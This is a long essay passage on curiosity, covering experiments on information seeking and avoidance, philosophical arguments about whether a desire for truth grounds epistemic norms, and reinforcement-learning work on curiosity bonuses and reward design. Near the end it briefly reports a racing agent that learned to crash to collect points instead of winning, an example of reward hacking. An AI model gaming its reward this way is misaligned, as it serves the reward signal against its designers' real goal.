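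Hsee and Ruan got similar results with other unpleasant things, including photographs of repulsive insects. Pacific Standard's *Aren’t You Dying to Know What This Story Is About?* describes one experiment in which 53 students sat at screens with 48 buttons, each marked "nails" (for the unpleasant sound of fingernails on a chalkboard), "water" or "?". Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* reports that people who faced uncertainty and acted to resolve it felt worse overall than people who had been certain from the start.

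Savouring explains none of this, since nobody looks forward to a shock. A general desire for truth could explain it, because that desire would extend to whether a pen is live, and so could a wish to settle an open question. Interest in particular topics explains it less well, since hardly anyone has a lasting interest in whether a discarded pen is live. If people have many separate curiosities rather than one general desire for truth, some of them arise on the spot, when a person notices an open question and has an easy way to answer it.

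Not every experiment has found that people prefer uncertain shocks. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (2022) gave people a choice of shocks while they sat alone with their thoughts. They showed no clear preference for the type whose strength was uncertain, and a large majority tried all four types. Many said afterwards that they had been curious, for example about how two of the shocks differed. More people shocked themselves in the first study than in the second, where they could try every strength before the thinking period began. It seems that they wanted to know what each shock was like and lost some of their interest once they did. This is what one would expect if people wanted uncertainty resolved, since a shock of random strength never stops being uncertain. (Whether people also linger over random material from which there is nothing to learn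 is a separate question, which matters more for machines.)

The same pull appears in studies that don't use shocks. *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* (2020) found that choosing to see images of death, violence or harm engaged much the same brain areas as ordinary curiosity, though the paper warns against concluding that the choice is "rewarding". People also want to know how things would have turned out if they had chosen differently, even though the answer can cause regret. *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (Lau, Sakaki and colleagues, 2026) studied this urge by scanning people's brains during a version of a game in which players inflate a balloon and risk bursting it. *The seductive lure of curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama) reviews such findings and concludes that people pay, risk shocks and accept bad feelings for information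 they cannot use.

### Not wanting to know

Yet people also turn down true answers, even when they are free. *Information Avoidance* (2017), by Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein, limits the term to cases where people know the information is available and would decline it even if it were free. Some people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable brain disorder, choose not to take the test that would tell them whether they will develop it. Investors tend to check their portfolios less when the market has fallen, although looking does not change their losses.

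*How people decide what they want to know* (2020), by Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein, offers one account of why people seek some information and avoid other information. In this account, people estimate whether information would help them act, how it would make them feel, and whether it would help them make sense of the things they think about. They seek the information if the total of these estimates is positive, avoid it if the total is negative, and are indifferent if it is near zero. The third consideration is the closest the account comes to a desire for truth, and it depends on what a person already thinks about.

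Avoidance does less damage to a general desire for truth than it seems to, because a desire can exist and still lose. Someone who refuses the Huntington's test may want to know and be more afraid of knowing. It does rule out a general desire so strong that it usually wins, and it also shows that discomfort with open questions has limits, because people who refuse the test may live with one for decades. Indifference is harder to explain away. Nobody dreads learning how many motes of dust are on a desk, and it is difficult to find anyone who wants to know. (Counting them would be a chore, but most people would hardly thank a stranger for the number.)

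### Interest and discomfort

People may also differ in why they are curious. Daphna Shohamy, Ran Hassin, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Schooler have studied two kinds of trait curiosity in research that the John Templeton Foundation funded. People high in general interest curiosity enjoy exploring and take pleasure in how much there is still to learn. People high in deprivation curiosity are bothered by not knowing and want the missing answer to end the discomfort. According to Schooler, the second group tends to accept fake news, and deprivation curiosity can also lead people to form false memories. On its website, the foundation reports no such tendency for interest curiosity, which it links to intellectual humility.

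If this holds up, it is the most direct evidence that some curiosity seeks any answer rather than a true one. Hume suspected something similar when he traced nosiness to the discomfort of doubt. But the foundation's article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes and relies on the researchers' own descriptions, so it is only a reason to take the idea seriously. The association could also have other causes. People who are poor at judging claims may find ignorance more stressful because they often end up confused, or both traits may come from the lack of intellectual humility that Schooler describes.

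Accepting a falsehood also doesn't prove that a person was indifferent to truth. Nobody can believe a news story while thinking it false, so even a gullible reader takes the story to be true. Someone may want the truth and be careless about getting it, much as someone may want to be healthy and eat badly. A better test would be to see what these readers do when they have an easy way to check the story. If they don't use it because they already feel settled, they probably wanted the feeling of having an answer.

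### Which hypothesis fits best

The evidence best fits the hypothesis that people have many separate curiosities, provided that noticing an uncertainty can start one. This hypothesis explains why students wait for some answers but skip others, and why people accept a shock for some magic tricks but not others. It also fits the weak link that Whatley and colleagues found between general curiosity and curiosity about particular trivia questions. If one general desire lay behind every curiosity, people who had more of it should have been noticeably more curious about the trivia.

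A desire to resolve uncertainty is the best explanation for the pen results and may explain the monkey results, but it doesn't fully explain curiosity. The student with 32 possible capitals has more uncertainty to resolve than the student with two, but is less curious. The misinformed football fan, once corrected, wants to know the real result, which suggests that she wanted more than to end her doubt.

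None of these experiments directly tested whether truth matters to curious people, because the pens really were live or dead and the trivia studies supplied correct answers. A better test would sell people answers to each question from two sources, one confident but unreliable and the other reliable but more expensive. If curious people paid extra for reliability even when nobody would find out whether the answer was right, that would show they wanted more than closure. It would still show only that they wanted the truth about those questions.

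People may still have a weaker general desire for truth. Someone might not want to count dust motes but still not want to be wrong about them. The participants in these studies mostly lacked answers and were seldom misinformed, so the studies reveal little about how much people mind being wrong. Kang and colleagues did find more activity in the putamen, another part of the brain that responds to rewards and punishments, when students saw the correct answer after guessing incorrectly. They suggest that the students may have felt their mistakes as a kind of punishment. If so, it isn't clear whether the students minded having believed something false or just losing at a quiz.

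## Can a desire for truth explain why we ought to follow the evidence?

The experiments do not rule out a weak general desire not to be wrong, and some philosophers have argued that we ought to follow the evidence only because we have a desire of this kind. The simplest form of their argument is as follows.

1. People have a standing desire to believe truths and avoid falsehoods.
2. Anyone who desires something has a reason to take the means to it.
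3. Believing what the evidence supports is the means to believing truths and avoiding falsehoods.
4. So people have a reason to believe what their evidence supports.

The argument explains epistemic norms using only ordinary facts about what people want and how they can get it, so it appeals especially to philosophers who think science can describe everything that exists.

Defenders usually cite curiosity as evidence that people have such a desire, and Grimm quotes three of them. Alvin Goldman grants that people may have evolved to want truth because knowing their surroundings helps them survive, but he thinks they now want it for its own sake. William Alston says humans have "a built-in drive to get to the truth about things that pique their ...". Michael Lynch says people sometimes want to know something just for the sake of knowing it. Richard Foley also connects curiosity with the value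 people place on truth.

These observations concern particular questions, while the argument needs a desire for truth in general. Alston first limits the drive to things that arouse curiosity, but he drops this limit when he concludes that truth makes a belief good and falsity makes it bad. Jonathan Kvanvig defends the wider claim. He says that nobody has a separate interest in whether Wyoming is north of Mexico, but that people have a general interest in truth, which applies to each truth just as a universal law applies to each thing.

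Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, explains why it is easy to slide from thinking that curious people want truth for its own sake to thinking that they want every truth. Satisfying curiosity, like satisfying thirst, seems good in itself. But thirst is only for drink, whereas a curious mind seems able to take an interest in anything.

The premise about taking the means can also be read in two ways. Philosophers used to say that wanting to ask a question gives a student a reason to raise her hand. According to *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a Harvard philosophy seminar, many now think she has that reason only if she has a reason to ask the question. On the newer view, someone with a pointless wish to count the blades of grass in a park may have no reason to buy a clicker. Wanting truth would then not be enough, because truth would also have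 to be worth wanting. Goldman, Alston and Lynch argue from value. They hold that true belief is valuable in itself and that a belief is justified when it does well at bringing about true belief. Philosophers call this account teleological because it starts from a goal.

### Does curiosity make true beliefs valuable?

In *Some Epistemic Roles for Curiosity*, Whitcomb (2018) tries several ways of explaining value in terms of curiosity. The simplest is that a true belief is valuable because the person who holds it is curious about the matter. But curiosity normally ends once the answer is known. If someone wonders whether it froze last night and then sees ice on the birdbath, on this view her belief that it froze would lose its value as soon as she acquired it.

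Past curiosity might give a true belief its value instead, though it is hard to say which past curiosity counts. If a woman loved dinosaurs at seven, thought about them occasionally at twelve and finds them dull at forty, it isn't obvious how much her interest at each age adds to the value of her true belief about the asteroid. A defender of this view could accept some vagueness here. Whitcomb's more serious objection is that a true belief can be better than a false one even if the believer was never curious, as with beliefs about the exact number of grains of sand on the earth.

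Nenad Miščević has denied that knowledge is any better than ignorance on matters wholly unconnected with a person's curiosity. Whitcomb replies by imagining two people, one who knows every truth unconnected with his curiosity and another who knows none of them, and argues that the first is surely better off as a knower. Most people would probably agree, but "better off as a knower" could just mean "has more knowledge". A stamp collector with more stamps is better off as a collector in the same sense, and that doesn't show that stamps are worth having.

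A different repair appeals to what people would be curious about in better circumstances. Some theories of well-being say that what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew all the facts. The same move fails for curiosity, because someone who knew all the facts would have nothing left to be curious about. Goldman's version is subtler, and Whitcomb calls it the most detailed on offer. Goldman distinguishes three kinds of curiosity, and a true belief gets its value by satisfying any of them:

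- *Occurrent* curiosity is what a person has while attending to a question.
- *Dispositional* curiosity is what she has if she would become curious on attending to it. A man driving to work isn't thinking about how his grandparents met, but he would wonder if somebody raised it.
- *Extended* curiosity goes further. The man doesn't care about the passenger list of some ship, and wouldn't if asked. But if it is a fact that his grandmother sailed on that ship under a false name, and learning this would make him care, he has extended curiosity about the list.

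Extended curiosity covers many questions, since learning some surprising related fact would make us curious about most dull ones. Whitcomb thinks it doesn't cover enough, because no knowledge would make some religious people curious about whether God exists. A true belief on that question is as valuable for them as for anyone else, but on Goldman's theory it has no value. Goldman could doubt that anyone is quite so closed to the question, but the theory is supposed to explain what makes a true belief valuable, and it would be odd if its value depended on how stubborn the believer was.

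Miščević (2017), in *Epistemic Value. Curiosity, Knowledge and Response-Dependence*, avoids this problem by counting a state of mind as epistemically valuable if a normally or ideally curious thinker would be motivated to reach it. Similarly, on some accounts, a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in good light. The stubborn believer is then not a counterexample, because the standard is the curious thinker's motivation, not his. Curiosity can also end with the answer, because the test is only whether the thinker would set out to reach it.

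The ideal thinker is hard to describe. If we define her as curious about everything, questions about grains of sand count only because of our definition. If she is curious only about what deserves curiosity, something other than her curiosity makes those questions deserving. The original argument also needs a desire that the believer has. Telling the stubborn man that a better inquirer would want to know gives him a reason only if he has some reason to be like her.

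Miščević also argues that a modest kind of knowledge, not bare true belief, has value, because a true belief without support cannot rationally survive even slight contrary evidence. The curious thinker would then want a belief that is supported as well as true, which would bring evidence closer to the goal itself. But using "rationally" here presupposes that people ought to respond to evidence, which is what the argument was meant to explain.

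Michael Brady, to whom Whitcomb refers his readers, objects to the whole approach. He argues that people can care about an answer for its own sake even if it isn't worth having in itself, and that nothing lets us infer its worth from their caring. A man might want, for its own sake, to own more bottle tops than his neighbour, but his wanting this does not make it valuable.

The most promising reply comes from Ram Neta, whom Grimm quotes. Neta holds that knowledge is part of the well-being of an inquisitive creature, as health, friendship and love are. Getting answers would then be good for curious creatures in a way that getting bottle tops is not. This seems plausible for the answers people care about, but much less so for answers about grains of sand, which an account of epistemic norms also has to cover.

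The other option is to drop the claim about value and return to the older view of reasons, on which wanting something is enough to give someone a reason to pursue it. Brady's gap is then not a problem. But people have the reason only where they have the desire, so whether this option works depends on how far the desire for truth extends.

### The dust on the desk

Grimm turns that question into a dilemma, using an example. Someone who feels lazy scans a desktop for motes of dust, counts distractedly and concludes that there are 18. The method is so sloppy that the answer is little better than a guess. Even if there happen to be 18, the belief isn't justified, as most people would agree. The dilemma is about what makes it a bad belief.

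Goldman and Alston can't easily explain what is wrong with counting the dust sloppily, because they restrict the value of truth to topics that interest people. Goldman asks who came sixth in the women's breaststroke at the 1976 Olympics, and what the 323rd entry is in the Wichita, Kansas, phone directory. He concludes that true answers to such questions have no value, even from a purely intellectual point of view. Alston says much the same about memorising phone books. But if a true belief about the dust has no value, the believer loses nothing by counting sloppily, and there is no basis for the criticism.

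Lynch and Kvanvig can explain what is wrong with the sloppy counter's guess, because they think every truth has some value, though other concerns nearly always outweigh it. But Grimm finds it absurd that knowing the number of dust motes is worth anything in itself. In *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, he supports this with the example of a piece of paper lying face down on a library desk. Most people would turn it over. If truth as such attracted them, they should be just as drawn to counting the 53 motes beside it, or to joining their existing beliefs in pairs with "and", which would also produce new truths.

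Kvanvig and Lynch can answer that life is short and the paper has extra attractions. Grimm replies that if counting dust eventually became worth doing for an immortal, immortality would be a dreary prospect. He thinks people are drawn to the paper by something more specific than truth, such as a chance to read about someone else's business. Similarly, a person can want to read *Don Quixote* for its own sake because it is funny and poignant, yet have no desire at all to read the small print in a Sears catalogue. It would be a mistake to infer that she has a general desire to read which the catalogue satisfies only slightly.

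This argument is persuasive about what people want, but it is weaker against Lynch, who is talking about what is good, because something can be good even if nobody wants it. McGrath's objection works against both versions. Suppose a true belief about the length of a ball of dust on the floor last Tuesday has some tiny value. That value should then give only a tiny reason to believe anything about the dust. But someone who measured it and got two inches has a very strong reason to believe it was two inches long.

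Lynch might answer that if nobody cares either way, even a tiny value is enough to favour believing two inches, because nothing competes with it. But suppose someone offers the person a thousand pounds to believe that the dust was three inches long, and she manages it. The money far outweighs the tiny value, so on balance she may have done well. Her belief is still as unjustified as it would have been without the money. The strength of evidence doesn't seem to vary with how much anyone cares about the topic.

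### Kelly's film

Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, has made the most influential objection to the argument from desire. In *Online Papers*, a page of summaries of his work, he grants that the view is popular among epistemologists and philosophers of science but calls it "ultimately indefensible". He points out that he has no wish to believe the truth about countless subjects, such as whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed or whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child. He says he does not even prefer true beliefs about these things to false ones.

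Kelly also wants to avoid some truths, such as how a film he hasn't seen ends. If he overhears somebody leaving the cinema describe the ending, he has good evidence about it and good reason to believe what he heard. He is like Max, who badly wanted not to know that Lucia dies. Since he has these reasons without a desire for the truth, Kelly concludes that the reasons don't come from the desire.

One reply is that the desire for truth exists but is outweighed by a stronger one. Kelly might want to know the film's ending but want the suspense more. This works well enough for the film, but the Harvard handout raises the question of what outweighs the desire for truth in the case of Humphrey's siblings. Nothing competes with it there, and Kelly reports that he has no desire to know at all.

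A defender could reply that Kelly has a tacit desire for the truth, or that he would have one in other circumstances. He would certainly care about Humphrey's family if he were writing Humphrey's biography. But a person who would want a snow shovel if she moved to Norway has no reason to buy one while she lives in Cairo, so a desire that Kelly would have is a weak basis for a reason he has now.

His claim not to mind being wrong is harder to accept. Given a free choice between a true belief and a false one about Humphrey, many people would probably take the true one without hesitation. If people have a standing aversion to falsehood even on dull subjects, that would explain what is wrong with guessing about dust, since a guess will probably be false.

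A desire to avoid error can't explain why evidence sometimes requires a person to form a belief he would rather not have. In Kelly's film example, someone who hears the ending and neither believes nor disbelieves it has avoided falsehood completely. Only a desire to have the truth could explain why he should believe it, and Kelly would rather not know the ending.

### A desire that switches on

The defender might say that the desire needn't be constant, provided that it appears whenever somebody takes up a question. Nobody wants to know the number of motes on a desk until they wonder about it, and then they briefly do. Grimm considers a version of this on which a person cannot form a real belief about something without caring what the truth about it is. He answers that the lazy counter's interest is practical, since the counter wants to rest his mind or put off work, whereas curiosity was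 meant to supply a purely intellectual interest.

That answer seems a little hasty. The original argument works with any desire for the truth about the dust, whatever prompted it, and anyone who seriously asks how many motes there are presumably wants the right number. So the reply does cover deliberate inquiry.

Many beliefs, however, don't begin with inquiry. A commuter glances at a parked van and comes to believe that it is white, without wondering about anything. The Harvard handout suggests that automatic beliefs on trivial subjects make a better test than the sloppy count, because nobody can say that the topic had become interesting. The commuter's belief can still be well or badly founded. If he knows that the street lamp was orange, he should be less sure of the van's colour. In the film case, the person deliberately refuses to consider the question, so the desire for truth never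 becomes active.

A bolder version holds that beliefs aim at truth by their nature, and that anyone who has a belief takes on its aim. Kelly objects that everyone has a heart, and hearts have the function of pumping blood, but it doesn't follow that everyone has the goal of having a heart that pumps blood. A person might never have thought about it, or might want to die. The proposal also doesn't apply to someone who has strong evidence but hasn't yet formed a belief, even though that person ought to respond to the evidence.

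### People who don't care

A desire for truth may be enough to explain why we ought to follow the evidence, because almost everyone has it. The handout compares this to Kant on prudence. People tell each other to save for old age without adding "if you want to be happy", because they can safely assume that everyone does. In the same way, they might not need to add "if you care about truth" when they say "look at the evidence".

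But the comparison suggests that epistemic norms would not bind a person who lacked the desire, and McGrath, like Kornblith, hopes for an account on which they bind everyone. Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, doubts that there is any one goal everyone shares. He also points out that desires change. Someone may want a walk at six and not at nine, but a person who sees a cat on a mat has reason to believe it is there even when he is tired or distracted.

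Willoughby's own solution is to base the norms on the many other desires that true beliefs help people satisfy, so he doesn't need to appeal to curiosity. He also denies that epistemic norms have force for everyone in every case, and Goldman could deny this too. This position is consistent, but it conflicts with the common view that someone who dismisses plain evidence is making a mistake whether or not he cares.

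Ernest Sosa sets aside whether truth is valuable and whether anyone wants it. People judge performances in many practices by each practice's own goal, and he proposes that judging beliefs is one of these practices, with truth as its goal. A move in the card game whist is good if it helps to win tricks, whatever one thinks of whist, and an assassin can make a skilful shot that ought never to happen. Sosa's own example is an expert on guns who comes to abhor them but can still judge marksmanship better than anyone. He calls a belief "adroit" if it comes from a reliable ability to get things right, and "apt" if it is true because of that ability.

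Sosa's view handles the cases of the dust, Humphrey and the film because it makes no difference what the believer cares about. Grimm objects that a person can disregard a judgment made by the standards of a practice. He imagines someone who soberly weighs the evidence, concludes that God does not exist and is miserable as a result. Judged by how much comfort it gives, this belief is terrible, but nobody thinks the person is obliged to give it up for that reason. If the same person had reached the conclusion by a random guess, he ought to reconsider it, and this "ought" seems to bind him whether he likes it or not. Sosa doesn't explain why truth differs from comfort in this respect.

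One possible answer is that whist players can leave the table, whereas people go on forming beliefs as long as they are awake, so they can't avoid the standard that applies to beliefs. This may be part of why epistemic criticism feels so hard to escape, but it probably doesn't explain why we ought to follow the evidence. A prisoner whose guards make him play whist every evening can't leave the game either, and he has no obvious reason to play it well.

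### What other people need to know

Grimm also grounds the duty to follow the evidence in the goal of true belief, but he treats that goal as shared rather than personal. He argues that people depend on each other for information and can't foresee what others will need, so everyone has an obligation to be a good source on any subject. Kelly may not care about Humphrey's family, but Humphrey's biographer will need accurate information about it and might one day ask him. Even the Wichita directory has needed a fact-checker. Grimm compares true belief to clean water. A man whose valet always carries water for him has no personal use for the river, but it would still be wrong for him to dump a barrel of sludge into it. Careless beliefs similarly contaminate the information that other people rely on.

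This gives a reason to avoid sloppiness on every subject without claiming that dust is interesting. It also makes epistemic norms rest on a moral obligation to help other people, and Grimm admits that the source of that obligation is no less mysterious. The Harvard handout raises two further problems. If a remote chance that someone will need a thing obliged people to preserve it, it would be wrong to crumple a blank sheet of paper. And if possible interests count, Goldman can appeal to them without bringing in other people, since almost anyone could conceivably become interested in the number of motes.

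In a chapter of the MIT doctoral thesis *The true, the good and the justified*, Gélineau (2025) rejects accounts that ground epistemic norms in the usefulness of truth to communities. On these accounts, the norms could permit some members to hold false beliefs whenever that served the community better. They would also often fail to require belief, because the community's aims would be served as well if a person held no view. Someone who overheard the end of a film, for example, could hold no view about it and protect everyone else by telling them not to ask him. Such accounts also have no satisfactory answer about people who live entirely alone. A castaway who will never speak to anyone again should presumably not guess at the depth of a lagoon, and it would be strange if the reason were the effect on other people. The example works best for questions with no practical consequences, since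 a wrong guess about the lagoon could lead the castaway to drown.

### One false belief for many true ones

A person with a strong and fully general desire for truth might still have reason to ignore the evidence, because following the evidence is not always the best way to gain true beliefs. Imagine that a vain millionaire will open his private library to a student if she sincerely believes that he is a great poet. She has read his poems and has good evidence that he is not. If she could talk herself into believing it anyway, she would gain one false belief and thousands of true ones. By the premise about taking the means to our ends, her desire for truth gives her a reason to do so, but her belief about the poems would still be unjustified.

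McGrath raises this problem against the whole family of views. Berker (2013) compares it, in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, with the familiar objection to moral theories that would sacrifice a few people to benefit many. A defender could reply that the student wants the truth about each question separately, so gains on botany don't make up for a loss on poetry. This rules out the trade, but the student would then need a desire for truth about every single question, which brings back the problem raised by the dust and Humphrey examples.

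Gélineau thinks the objection fails against a more modest theory. The critics assume that "epistemic value" is a kind of value, which people ought to promote as much as possible, but he argues that the phrase is only a placeholder. The theory needs only the claim that a belief is justified when the person formed it in a way likely to lead to the truth. The student's belief about the poems fails that test, however many books it brings her. This seems right, and it preserves the connection between evidence and truth. But it gives up what made the argument from desire attractive, because a placeholder doesn't give anyone a reason to care.

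In another chapter, Gélineau therefore divides the norms into two kinds. The value of truth explains the substantive norms. The basal norms come from the proper working of the mechanisms by which people form and revise beliefs, and would hold even if truth had no value. A basal norm could easily cover the dust and film examples, since a mind that ignores what it has just heard is working badly whatever the subject. One can still ask why anybody should want a mind that works properly, so Grimm's complaint against Sosa may return here. But on Gélineau's division, at least, one desire no longer has to explain every norm.

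McGrath distinguishes the question of why people should care, in general, about having beliefs that fit epistemic norms from the question of what makes a particular piece of evidence a reason to believe a particular thing. A person who wants the truth has a good answer to the first question. But when she sees ice on the birdbath, her reason to believe that it froze seems to be the ice, not her desire for truth.

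### Which questions to ask

Evidence doesn't determine which questions we should investigate, and curiosity more plausibly explains that choice. Sosa separates the question of whether a belief is apt from what he calls intellectual ethics, which concerns the topics that deserve attention. A man who spends his life counting blades of grass may have impeccable beliefs about grass and still be wasting his mind. Kelly describes good theoretical reasoning as a hybrid virtue, which involves sensitivity to two very different kinds of reasons. A person's goals help to determine which questions she takes up, but the answers she should accept depend on the evidence.

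Philip Kitcher has the most developed account of how curiosity could sort important truths from trivial ones. According to Whitcomb, Kitcher holds that a truth is significant for someone if it answers a question she is curious about, or is relevant to such an answer. For example, someone might wonder how a seed becomes a plant. The fact that genes control development is part of the answer, so it is significant for her. The fact that genes are made of DNA is relevant to that answer, so it is significant for her too, even if she has never wondered about DNA and would find the chemistry tedious. In this way, a few questions that people find fascinating make many other truths significant, including ones they find dull.

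Whitcomb considers this proposal promising, and it avoids at least one of the difficulties that undermined attempts to derive the value of true belief from curiosity. It doesn't have to show that every truth is valuable, because its purpose is to identify the trivial ones. Grimm adds that some kinds of question arouse curiosity much more reliably than others. People who notice that the tide is sometimes high and sometimes low tend to want to know why, and they could ask endless questions of the form "why this rather than that?" This may be why curiosity looks boundless, but an endless set of questions can still exclude some, just as the even numbers exclude the odd ones.

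Grimm separates such puzzlement from a nosier interest in what other people are doing, which he traces to practical concerns. He suggests that readers follow gossip about professors who might change universities but would soon tire of the same gossip about universities near Alpha Centauri. On Kitcher's account, the curious person decides whether nosiness makes a truth significant, which some will find too generous.

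The account also needs a theory of relevance, which Whitcomb notes it still lacks. If any connection counts as relevance, nearly everything becomes significant again. If relevance requires a closer connection, the number of dust motes on a desk will usually be trivial, but not always. Someone who wonders why her study is dusty again an hour after she cleaned it has a good reason to count them carefully.

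## Why build in curiosity instead of seeking information only when it pays?

The woman who counts the dust in her study has a use for the number, and a machine could likewise seek information only when it had a use for it. The maze agent instead earns its curiosity bonus in any unfamiliar chamber, including useless ones. The bonus helps an agent that would otherwise try doors at random, but a better planner might not need it.

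The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do at its other goals if it learns something first. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) traces the idea to a 1966 paper on decision theory by Ronald Howard. A small gambling problem shows how to calculate it.

### Two levers

A safe lever gives a reward of 0.6 on every pull. An unknown lever is equally likely to give 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull. With one pull left, the safe lever is better because the unknown one gives 0.5 on average.

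With two pulls left, pulling the safe lever twice earns 1.2. An agent that tries the unknown lever first has an even chance of getting 1 or 0. If it gets 1, it pulls the same lever again and ends with 2. Otherwise it switches to the safe lever and ends with 0.6. The average is 1.3, so trying the unknown lever is now better.

The first try lowers the expected reward on that pull by 0.1. But it raises the expected reward on the last pull from 0.6 to 0.8 (the average of 1 and 0.6), so the information is worth 0.2. Each further pull adds another 0.2, so the information is worth 1.8 to an agent with ten pulls left, including the first try.

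Information has this kind of value only if it could change what the agent does. Suppose the unknown lever gave a reward of either 0.5 or 0. Trying it would still remove one bit of uncertainty, but the agent would go back to the safe lever whatever it found, so the information would be worth nothing.

Suppose an agent expects an average reward of 0.6 from a lever it knows and 0.5 from one it has never tried. If it looks only one step ahead, it will never try the unknown lever, however many pulls it has left. A curiosity bonus of more than 0.1 for the first try would fix this. But the bonus doesn't depend on how many pulls remain, so it would also make the agent try the unknown lever on its last pull, when it can no longer use what it learns and gets 0.1 less on average.

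### Planning through one's own learning

An ideal planner needs no bonus because it counts everything it has observed as part of its situation. For this planner, making the last pull after seeing the unknown lever pay 1 is a different situation from making it after seeing the lever pay 0. It works out the best move in each and then works backwards to the first pull. Researchers call this a Bayes-adaptive decision problem. In outline,

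value of an action = expected reward now + γ × (average value of the best plan from what the agent will then know)

where γ is the discount factor, and the average covers everything the agent might observe, weighted by how likely it currently thinks each observation is. The value of information is already inside the second term. Lidayan and colleagues describe such an agent as planning through its own learning.

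They illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where every meal is worth 21. A neighbouring bush has a one in ten chance of offering meals worth 150, and otherwise has no food. Crossing to the bush gives a reward of −5. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, eating the weed forever is worth 420, while trying the bush and returning to the weed if the bush is empty is worth 600.

Many common learning methods, including Q-learning, consider the distant future but still miss this plan, because they act as if their current estimates will never change. Even with the correct odds, a caterpillar using such a method would compare staying on the weed (420) with moving to the bush and staying there whatever it found (280). It would never leave the weed, because it would overlook the option of choosing its second move based on the result of the first.

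The ideal planner has no intrinsic motive to learn, and it will sometimes choose to remain ignorant. If γ is 0.5, the caterpillar cares much less about later meals. Staying is then worth 42 and exploring only about 14, so the best plan is never to find out about the bush.

The ideal plan is usually impossible to compute. An agent that makes 20 moves with four choices at each has more than a trillion possible sequences of moves, before it considers what it might observe along the way. The agent also needs sensible starting odds, since a caterpillar that was certain the bush was empty would never look. Designers therefore use simpler agents. A curiosity bonus takes little computation and makes up for some of what these agents leave out.

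### A reward that differs from the goal

The designer's real goal may not be the best reward for training a limited agent. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) develop this argument in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, where they separate the designer's goal, which they call fitness, from the reward the agent learns from. The optimal reward for a particular agent is the candidate that produces the highest average fitness when the agent lives and learns with it in many environments.

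The candidate rewards include fitness, so by definition the optimal reward never does worse than rewarding fitness directly. An ideal planner rewarded for fitness would gain nothing from a different reward, because it already does as well as its information allows. The simulations show how much a limited agent can gain from one.

In the first, a Q-learning agent lived on a 36-square grid with boxes in two corners. Its fitness was the amount of food it ate. To eat, it had to open a closed box and act on the very next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life and always contained food for the next 10,000. The best of the 54,000 reward functions tested gave a high reward for eating, but also penalized hunger less when the agent opened a box (−0.01) than at other times (−0.05). Agents trained on it spent the first half of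 their lives opening empty boxes, so when the food arrived they had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them. They also learned to run back and forth between the two boxes, whereas agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one of them. Some other reward functions led to even more box-opening, but the agents then neglected to eat.

The design of the first simulation favours play because the first half is empty. The rewards could also depend only on hunger and on whether the boxes were open, so the search had few other ways to help the agent. In the second, more striking simulation, a bird had to find a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and could see it only on arrival. After each meal, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird planned with a world model that took no account of where it had already looked, so it kept expecting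 food where it had found food before. Over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating ate about one worm on average, while birds that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward put a small weight on eating and a much larger one on making moves the bird had not made recently, and birds with this reward ate about 409.

That is still far from ideal. By a rough count, a bird that remembered which corridors it had just checked would need about nine steps per worm and could eat around 1,100. The curiosity bonus partly compensated for a bad memory, but a better memory would have helped more. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally that well-designed rewards can offset an agent's limits.

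Finding a good reward takes a lot of computation, however, and trying 54,000 of them is hardly practical in a large environment. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, propose a method that adjusts the reward gradually during the agent's lifetime. But as the survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) points out, an agent with limited computing power has to choose between improving its reward and planning its next move. Designers who skip the search and choose a reward by hand can easily get it wrong. Lidayan and colleagues cite a racing agent that learned to crash to collect points, though its designers wanted it to win the race.

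### Evolution as the designer

For animals, natural selection takes the place of the designer's search, and the evidence suggests that they are born finding exploration rewarding. Singh and colleagues review this evidence, which ended the psychologist Clark Hull's view that all behaviour is driven by bodily needs, either directly or through learned associations with satisfying them. Hungry rats sometimes explore unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and will cross electrified grids to do it. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little opportunity to associate exploring with food. The appeal of exploring also lasts when no food follows, whereas a learned association with food would fade.

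The box simulation suggests why building in curiosity can help. Every environment had boxes worth opening, so a built-in reward for opening them was useful. The boxes' locations varied, so each agent had to learn them for itself. Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument from Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who say that a creature that fully understood the world would do best by wanting only to have as many descendants as possible. A creature without that understanding does better if it also wants things like food and sex. The simulations show only that curiosity could have evolved in this way.

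Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. Play is less directly related to reproductive success than eating is, but neither is reproductive success itself. This seems right about where rewards come from, but, as Goldman recognised, a desire can be an intrinsic motive even if it evolved because it was useful.

Psychologists have asked what this inherited curiosity should respond to. Some say that novelty attracts people, and others, including information-gap theorists, say that people prefer things they already partly understand. Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, proposed that both are special cases of one rule, that people are curious about whatever will most improve their ability to respond well in the future. The later *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* describes a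 person surrounded by many things, who will meet some of them again and earn a reward for responding correctly to each. The person doesn't have time to learn about all of them, so it is best to explore those where learning adds most to the usefulness of what the person knows.

A simplified calculation shows how both kinds of curiosity can follow from this. Let c be how well someone already knows a thing, from 0 to 1, and suppose that another look improves their knowledge in proportion to what is left to learn, 1 − c. The look is more useful if they are likely to meet the thing again. If everything is equally likely to reappear, the most useful things to explore are the completely unfamiliar ones, where c is 0. But suppose the chance of meeting something again is proportional to c. A city that a student has barely heard of seldom comes up, for example, so there may be little point in learning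 about it. The usefulness of a look is then proportional to c(1 − c), which is greatest for things that are half known. This has the same form as the uncertainty term in the curve that Kang and colleagues fitted to their students' curiosity.

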